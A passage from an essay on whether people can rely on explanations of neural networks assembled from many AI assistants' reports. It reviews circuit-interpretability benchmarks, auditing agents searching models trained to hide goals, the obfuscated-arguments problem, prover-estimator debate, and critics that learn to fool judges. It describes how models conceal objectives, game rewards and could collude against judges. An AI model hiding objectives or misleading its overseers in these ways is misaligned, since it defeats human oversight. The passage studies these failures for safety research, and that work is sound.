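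As with frac_prevs, the model that wrote the summary could also rely on examples of inputs and outputs, and the scores suggest that it did. GPT, Claude and Gemini all scored between 0.17 and 0.24 higher on whole tasks than on component descriptions. If the summaries depended on the component reports, mistakes in those reports should have made them worse, and a circuit with two components has two chances for a mistake. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since a component description has to get the mechanism right while a task description only has to say what the network does. But this also means that someone can write the task description from the examples alone.

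Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It had the same information and underlying model as HyVE, but they let it choose its own method. It described the whole task as accurately as HyVE did (both scored 0.767), but did worse on labels and component descriptions. It carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four.

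HyVE's division of the work helped explain the parts but made no difference to the account of the whole. On these circuits, that account meets the prediction standard at best. A fairer test of recombination would hide the examples and ask the summariser to predict how the network will behave after an untried intervention.

### Three-number addition in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained in the ordinary way. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". It has ten components, including five attention heads that bring the numbers to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

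Three of those heads carry the third number, C, and the researchers' own measurements show how well they cover for one another:

| Heads for C that the researchers ablated | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The main head | 75% |
| The main head and the first backup | 41% |
| The main head and both backups | 12% |

The agent that used Claude first guessed that the second backup was a main carrier of C. It rejected this guess after ablating the head and finding no loss of accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup whose effect would appear only when the other two heads were also ablated, and confirmed this by ablating all three.

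Here an agent found the same redundancy that led Mira and Tom to report that neither of their heads had a role. But HyVE's agent had been told which other components were in the circuit and what earlier work had established about them, and it could ablate them. An assistant who knew only about one head would have had no reason to pick those two others, and would probably have reported that the head did nothing. The example therefore supports a looser kind of tree, in which each assistant answers a small question but knows what the neighbouring components do. This adds very little reading with ten components, but with thousands somebody would have to choose which neighbours to tell each assistant about.

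Three people graded the agents' descriptions of the ten components:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had given the best account of whole tasks on the benchmark, but here it was wrong about seven components out of ten. It often treated a sign of the answer as a cause of it, a mistake that is easy to make at several points in this circuit. For example, the output of the model's last MLP layer points strongly towards the right answer, but when the researchers ablated that layer, accuracy fell only from 100 to 99 per cent. The result comes from one circuit and may not be typical of Gemini, but it does show that a good score on small artificial circuits may not carry over to an ordinary model. Somebody who received only the ten sentences from each agent might not be able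 to tell which set to believe. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to the people who review the results, so agents would have to send more than their answers up the tree.

### Agents that study each component alone

Haklay and colleagues built something closer to a strict question tree. They took six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Two find the indirect object, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others complete acronyms, compare years, recall the colour of an object, and track which object is in which box. The circuits have between eight and 64 components.

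The researchers again supplied the list of components. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, studied each component independently. It received 20 example prompts and could look at attention patterns, patch activity from one prompt into another, and estimate which words the component's output would favour. It also wrote new prompts to check whether a head worked with other verbs, with three people in the story, or with companies instead of people. It used these tools an average of 14.2 times per component.

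Then Claude Opus 4.1 read the reports and their summaries of the evidence, and grouped components with similar roles. It ran no experiments at this stage. Unlike HyVE's summariser, it could learn about the components only from the reports.

However, it only had to group heads that do the same kind of thing and describe each group, not explain how the groups work together as a circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, that explanation would mean noticing that some heads detect the repeated name and that others use this information to steer the heads that copy a name. An agent could group the heads correctly without noticing this connection.

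One of the agent's reports suggests that the connection might also be hard to recover from the reports. The agent studied a head that Wang and colleagues had identified as a name mover. It reported that the head finds the person who isn't currently acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient. In Wang and colleagues' account, the head can't do this without earlier heads that steer it away from the repeated name, so the agent credited one head with what several do together.

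The report may describe quite accurately when the head is active and what it copies. But if Ines read it, she would think that the hard part of the task happened in this head, and would have no reason to ask where the information about the repeated name came from. Attributing too much of the task to the head is a natural mistake for an agent that can see the whole task but only one component.

### Comparison with a single reading

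Haklay and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler system, which they call *one-shot*. For each component, they ran a fixed set of experiments and gave all the results to the same model, which had to describe the component in a single attempt, without running more experiments or testing its answer. Both systems used the same split and grouping method, so they differed only in how the assistants studied individual components.

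Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the published ones. Both systems came fairly close to the human experts, though neither consistently equaled them. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, and being able to design experiments did not consistently improve its results.

That may be partly because published explanations are an unreliable standard for judging agents. Earlier researchers had classified one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. It attended most to the previous word in only 42 per cent of them. An agent that described the head accurately could therefore be marked down for disagreeing with the published explanation.

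An agent could also gain marks without learning anything from the network. When Haklay and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, it listed heads by number and gave their roles, largely as published. GPT-5, which did the grading, recalled parts of it too. Someone reading Claude's reports would probably not have noticed that it recognised the task, because it didn't mention this during its investigations and most of the reports used different terms from the original paper. Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it could still guess a mechanism broadly like the published one from a single example of the task.

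To see whether the systems relied on evidence at all, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Both systems became much less accurate once α went above 0.7, so they were using the evidence rather than only reciting the paper. Below that level the noise did little harm, even when the scrambled results had more weight than the real ones. Claude may have detected the pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

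Factored cognition would look better than it is if the assistants had memorised an explanation of the whole circuit from their training data. To try to avoid this, Khan and colleagues left two indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark. The paper describing the Llama circuit also appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested on it.

### Swapping heads to test the groups

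Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to judge the groups without comparing them to a published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping them should hardly affect the model. For each pair, they swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They did the same with the weights that determine what the heads write. They defined the distance between the two heads as the average of the two changes.

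A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The usual measure of this is the *silhouette score*. If a is a head's average distance from its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a head is at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the next, it scores (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. If the distances are the other way round, it scores −0.6, and it probably belongs in the other group. The average over all heads gives the score for a grouping:

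| Circuit | Heads | Experts | Agents | One-shot | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 8 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 27 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 64 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

(The scores for the agents and the one-shot system are averages over repeated runs.)

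The written reports evidently carried some information about what the heads do, because groupings based on them beat random ones on every circuit. On average, the experts' groups were better than the agents' on all five circuits. The gap was widest on the largest circuit, where the agents' groups scored closer to the random ones than to the experts'. The second-largest circuit showed almost no gap, and even the experts' groups were of little use there, so these results don't establish that reports become less adequate as circuits grow. The agents may have written worse reports on the largest circuit for some other reason. To find out whether the gap came from the reports or from how they were combined, somebody would have to give the same reports to a human expert, or let the model that sorts the heads run its own experiments.

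Results varied a lot between runs. On the acronym circuit, the agents averaged −0.02, but their best grouping scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. A tree could therefore recombine the reports several times and keep the grouping that scores best on the swap test, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better on the swap test also tended to agree better with the experts, but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relation.

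Redundancy can make the swap test misleading. If other heads compensate for the change, swapping two heads may not change the model's predictions, even when the two do completely different things. Two backup heads could therefore look interchangeable only because neither is needed at the moment. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Many investigators, one question

Anthropic's auditing agents pool much more work, though they don't divide the network. An *alignment audit* is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks et al., 2025), one of the agents tries to solve a puzzle that Anthropic had earlier set for teams of human researchers. Developers have trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and the agent has to find out what the goal is. It can talk to the model, search its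 training data and use interpretability tools. This tests the knowledge standard, because the agent has to uncover information the model has about itself but doesn't have to explain the mechanism.

A single investigator agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick with an early idea. When Marks and colleagues ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent collect their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

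This looks like strong evidence for recombination, but every investigator had the same question and access to the whole model. Nobody split anything, and the gain could come simply from having more attempts. If n investigators each have an independent 13 per cent chance of finding the goal, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

With four independent investigators, the chance that at least one finds the right answer is already 43 per cent, and with ten it is 75 per cent. The agent at the top would only have to recognise that answer. So the result doesn't show that the agent combined partial findings that no single investigator could have used. If "many" means ten or more, the result even suggests that the pool did worse than independent attempts with a perfect judge would have.

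One likely reason is that the attempts aren't independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the general argument that research agents share weights, assumptions and methods, so their uncertainties are correlated and their findings are hard to combine. Ten copies of one model may all settle on the same wrong idea. Another possible reason is that the agent at the top saw the right answer but chose a different one.

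Marks and colleagues caution that the success rates may not hold for other models, because they developed and tested the investigator on the same puzzle, though they took steps to limit the effect. They also report that the investigator had trouble keeping track of its work during a long investigation, a problem human auditors usually don't have. This is an argument for smaller questions, which leave less to keep track of.

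A second agent from the same project does divide the work, by kind of input. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, testing for some worrying behaviour in each. A person, rather than another agent, then reviews the conversations that look most worrying, which takes a great deal of reading. The agent found seven out of ten behaviours that researchers had planted.

### Evidence that nobody puts together

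*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, examines how an investigator can have the evidence and still miss the answer. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make up to ten guesses at the end. It found the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time with conversation alone and just over 50 per cent of the time with the best tools.

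Those tools delegate part of the job to a second model, which writes a varied set of prompts for the target to answer, and the investigator reads the results. One target praised people's work lavishly, but only if they said they were researchers at Anthropic. The investigator was unlikely to discover this in ordinary conversation. The tool prompted the target to write messages that a user might send, and because the target had been trained on conversations with such researchers, some of its messages began by mentioning Anthropic. The investigator worked out the rule from the target's answers to those messages. This method wouldn't work for the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because that model can't produce them.

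Tools for examining a network's internals gave mixed results overall, but sometimes helped a great deal. For one group of models that oppose AI regulation, the investigator never found the behaviour through conversation, but found it 88 per cent of the time with an *activation oracle*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders also helped in some cases. Across 50 ordinary prompts, the most active features in one such model included several about AI governance and regulation. The investigator guessed that the model had unusual opinions on these topics, and confirmed this by asking the model.

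In other cases the tools did their part and the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the output of each tool contained enough information to identify the behaviour, and found that it often did in cases where the investigator gave the wrong answer. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it:

- The investigator used a good tool only five or ten times, then went back to ordinary conversation.
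- It followed false leads, since some tools also produce signs of misbehaviour that isn't there.
- It saw the behaviour but took it for an accident, or failed to combine several pieces of evidence into the right hypothesis.

This matters for factored cognition because a tool's output, much like an assistant's report, is a correct answer to a narrow question that someone else has to interpret. These investigators had more context than the person at the top of a large tree would have. They could read the full output, question the target again and run another test, and they still missed things. So an assembled answer can be wrong even when the reports beneath it contain everything necessary. But an undivided investigator has the same problem, and the failure therefore can't be attributed to splitting up the work.

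### The missing comparison

The factored cognition hypothesis predicts that a recombiner who sees only reports can do about as well as an agent who has studied everything, if both sides spend the same effort. None of these experiments tests that. Three of them come close in different ways:

| Comparison | Result | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| HyVE against Claude Code, working freely | Equal on whole tasks | Both saw the examples, and nobody equalised the effort |
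| Independent agents against one-shot descriptions | About equal | Both systems split the circuit in the same way |
| Pooled investigators against one investigator | 42% against 13% | The pool did many times more work, and nobody divided the question |

The missing experiment wouldn't be very expensive. Suppose researchers chose circuits of about 20 components and allowed each method $20 per circuit. In the first method, one agent would spend the full $20 on the whole circuit. In the tree, 20 agents would each spend 90 cents on one component, which is what Claude cost in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, and the recombiner would have the remaining $2 to read their reports and write an explanation. Neither the single agent nor the recombiner would see examples of the network's outputs while writing its final explanation. A fresh reader would then use each explanation to predict the effects of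 interventions that neither method had tried, including some that ablate several components together.

A third group could help find the cause of any difference. Its recombiner would also see only reports, but could send questions to the agents who wrote them. If this group did much better than the second, the loss would come from what the initial reports left out, and another round of questions might fix it.

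With only 84 circuits, as in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, a difference between 60 and 70 per cent correct could easily arise by chance. Researchers would also need circuits of several sizes. One capable agent can probably examine a whole 20-component circuit at once, so it might well beat the tree at that size. Any advantage the tree has should appear as circuits become too large for one agent to examine. The most informative result would be whether the gap between the two narrows or widens as circuits grow.

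## Whether a person can rely on an answer assembled from assistants' reports

Suppose a tree of assistants has examined a network of 100 components, and Ines, at the top, receives the answer "This network has no hidden objective". The answer is based on one report per component. In a typical report, an assistant writes that component 37 passes on the date of a document and plays no part in pursuing any goal the developers didn't intend. Ines has read a one-page summary. If she believes it, the developers will release the model.

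### A hundred reports, one of them false

Tom thinks the answer is wrong. The model behaves a little better when its prompt mentions an evaluation, and he has good statistical reasons to think a hidden objective is the cause. But he can't say which report is false. If Ines asks about any one of them, he can only tell her that it has about a 1 per cent chance of being false.

Now suppose the network is harmless, all 100 reports are true, and Tom has misread his statistics. Both sides would tell Ines the same things as before. If she thoroughly checked ten reports chosen at random, she would find nothing wrong, but she would also find nothing wrong nine times out of ten if one of the 100 were false.

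In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running into the *obfuscated arguments problem* while testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a standard test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. A judge might see through this trick, because factoring is notoriously hard. The physics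 arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the error is. Let F be the false claim that the network has no hidden objective. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic:

1. Choose a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither side can settle. Assert "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, the first if it isn't.
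2. Defend "A" with another such claim, B. Assert "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". When A is true, both are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B.
3. Split every other step in the same way, and repeat.

Each round doubles the number of steps, but only one step is ever false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one. Few judges would accept an argument made of such sentences. In ordinary language, the debater instead picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and makes sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.

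This can happen even if nobody in the question tree lies. According to a reply under the post, the equivalent in amplification is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a tree can return a wrong answer and look just like a good tree until somebody works through all of it. "Does component 37 play any part in a hidden objective?" may well be such a question, since an assistant who sees only component 37 can't know what later components do with the date.

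Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough or robust enough that random checks would probably expose a flaw. Suppose Ines's conclusion would fail only if at least 30 of the 100 reports were wrong. If 30 were wrong, checking ten at random would give her about a 98 per cent chance of finding a wrong one. Her chance would be only 10 per cent if a single false report could overturn the conclusion and just one was false.

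A person could have every report checked if there were 100 of them, but not if the full argument were too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer through a short calculation, while an argument that a person could judge has too many steps for the system to produce.

### Giving the critic a different job

Tom loses because he has to name the false report. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has two AI players, a *prover* and an *estimator*, and goes as follows:

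1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the original claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. For example, it can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
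4. The prover scores points if the new probabilities differ from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. The estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players repeat the process with it. At the bottom, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Ignoring a weight that grows from round to round, the prover's score in each round is

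s × (M − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and s is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. M is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, according to a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities or, at the bottom, according to the human.

In Ines's case, the estimator can account for one false report among the 100 without identifying it, by giving the overall answer a probability of 0 and each report a probability of 0.99. If the prover picks a report and claims that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 when the report is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The total over all 100 reports is 99 × 0.01 − 0.99 = 0, so the prover can't expect to gain from the error unless it knows which report is false.

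Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always do about this well against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. The estimator only needs probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict, and it can produce these without finding the flaw.

### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities when all 100 reports are true. It would then reject a true answer while being wrong by only 0.01 about each report. To limit this, the guarantee for honest provers requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

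chance that the overall answer is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies are favourable. Someone would have to overturn 15 of the 60 to remove the majority. If they choose the 15 at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. With 9,000 studies split in the same proportion, ρ would still be 4.

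The paper's definition can be applied to Ines's answer, although the paper doesn't discuss explanations of networks. If one false report is enough to overturn the answer, a 1 per cent chance of error in each of the 100 reports can make the answer certain to be wrong, as the estimator's probabilities did. So ρ is 100, the worst possible value for 100 reports.

Grouping the reports doesn't help. The prover would have to group them, perhaps in pairs over seven levels, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split. Then ρ is only 2 at each level, but the number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. Here that is 2⁷ = 128, so the developers might as well check every report. The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split.

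Other claims about networks would do better:

| True claim | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 100 components serves a hidden objective. | One wrong report | 100 |
| The same, if any hidden objective would need at least 25 components | 25 wrong reports at once | 4 |
| Component 37 serves a hidden objective, so the network has one. | A wrong report on component 37 | 1 |

A prover who has found a hidden objective can therefore defend the finding easily, but one who correctly says there is none may be unable to defend that claim. Establishing the case in the second row would be very useful, but nobody knows how many components a hidden objective needs, and a check for the factors of RSA-2048 might need very few.

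If no stable argument is available, the prover loses on average even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, and Hubinger made the same choice when he had overseers withhold approval by default. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both doesn't do that.

The guarantee also requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. A network that can't correctly describe how it adds two numbers would be a poor prover in a debate about its own mechanism. The guarantee is also an average, implying that well-trained provers answer nearly all questions correctly, which gives limited assurance to an overseer who has to decide about one particular model. The theory is still being revised. In a 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the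 main theorem that came from their original definition of stability.

### Attempts to train debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and a stronger model judged the final subclaims. The estimator didn't reliably improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover hardly changed during training and often proposed subclaims unrelated to the claim it was supposed to split.

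This is weak evidence against the method. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the experiment began from the uncorrected theory. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and not only the models' size, though they list size among the likely causes. They also say that the results don't refute the method. They found that splitting a claim sensibly can be hard for a model even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone, but they didn't measure obfuscation.

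A simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training in which one model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a third judges it. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With the critic, its accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off there. The gain was about 45 per cent of the difference in accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

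But the critic also learned to fool the judge, by writing in capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible criticism because accuracy had collapsed in early experiments without a limit. The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate helped a weaker judge more than consultancy (advice from a single AI system) only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

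None of these experiments involved claims about a network's internals. A judge of such claims has an advantage that a judge of film reviews or historical arguments lacks.

### Claims that an intervention can check

If two assistants disagree about whether ablating an attention head lowers a model's accuracy, anyone with the weights can ablate it and measure the accuracy. They couldn't settle a disagreement about whether a tax cut caused a recession this way, because nobody can rerun the decade without the tax cut. The result of the ablation doesn't depend on which assistant is more persuasive or whether either is honest. A tree of assistants could therefore require every report to include the code for its measurements, and have a different assistant rerun it.

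Ines would have to insist on this, because agents don't always test their claims. When Khan and colleagues let a coding agent choose its own method, it intervened on the network in only about half the cases. Ines would also have to keep each measurement separate from its interpretation, because rerunning Mira's ablation would confirm the measurement but not Mira's conclusion.

Some claims are much easier to check than others:

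| Claim in a report | What an assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Ablating this head lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent on these prompts. | Run the same test again. |
| This head carries the third number. | Patch in activity from a sum with another third number, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. |
| This head does nothing else. | Look for other effects on a sample of text. |
| No other components matter for this behaviour. | Ablate some combinations of the others, but not all of them. |
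| The model never misbehaves. | Run it on inputs that somebody can produce. |

Each of the last three claims is that something doesn't exist, so a test can refute them but not establish them. Random sampling still gives some assurance. If a model behaves well on n randomly chosen inputs, a standard rule of thumb is that we can be 95 per cent confident its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but a model that answers a billion requests could still misbehave up to 300,000 times. The rule also doesn't help if somebody deliberately chooses an input that triggers misbehaviour, as a person who had the factors of RSA-2048 could.

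An intervention can sometimes replace an input that nobody can produce. If an assistant has found the component that checks for the factors, a researcher can force its output to the value that means "factors present" and watch what the model does, without knowing the factors. So a claim about a rare input can become testable once someone has found the mechanism it depends on. This method does not help test the claim that the model has *no* such mechanism, because there is no component to force.

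Ines's answer is a claim of that kind. Even if every measurement in her 100 reports is reproducible, her answer still depends on each report's statement that the component does nothing else.

### Relying on an answer and understanding it

Ines could rely on the tree's answer without understanding why it is true. But if the argument for the answer has a step that nobody can check, she might have no good reason to rely on it, even if she understands the argument.

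In amplification, the person mainly has to rely on the assistants' replies, and needs to understand only why those replies would settle the question. Nobody has to understand the whole argument. Similarly, in recursive reward modelling, the person has to understand only how the helpers' evaluations bear on the reward.

But a team that clears a finished model for release has to be much more reliable than one that only helps with training, since one wrong answer may cause a disaster.

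Some people think reliance is enough if it rests on someone's understanding. On this view, Ines is no worse off than a physicist who relies on 98 co-authors. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes that every answer people rely on can be traced back to a context where a human fully understood why it was correct, so that people don't have to defer much to the model. In a question tree, those contexts would be the individual workspaces. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect even less direct human judgement in future training. AI judges would assess the outputs, while people would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

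The opposing view is that the tree doesn't solve the overseer's original problem. Ines couldn't check the outputs of the network she began with, and she can't check the assistants' outputs either. Some of the assistants may be copies of the model under inspection. Debate between them might not help, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that it gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge. By contrast, a physicist's co-authors have careers to lose and usually don't share a hidden goal.

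This view seems too pessimistic about claims that an intervention can check. Ines can pick any measurement in the tree and have it rerun with code she trusts, a check she never had with the network's outputs alone. The view seems close to right about the claim that the network has no hidden objective. Even someone who understood every report and the whole explanation would know only how the parts they had been told about fit together.

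Evidence about the tree itself might entitle Ines to believe such an answer. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater could win by convincing the judge that any flaw would have been found. Developers could test this by training hidden objectives into similar networks and counting how often the tree finds them. Suppose Ines starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that her network has a hidden objective, and the tree never raises false alarms. If the tree finds half of the planted objectives, roughly the success rate of the best-equipped investigators that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, a clean report lowers her suspicion only to about 5 per cent. If it finds 95 per cent of them, her suspicion falls to about 0.6 per cent.

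These figures apply to real hidden objectives only if those are as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers can plant only objectives they have thought of, and a model that had learned to hide its objective from inspectors would probably be harder to catch.
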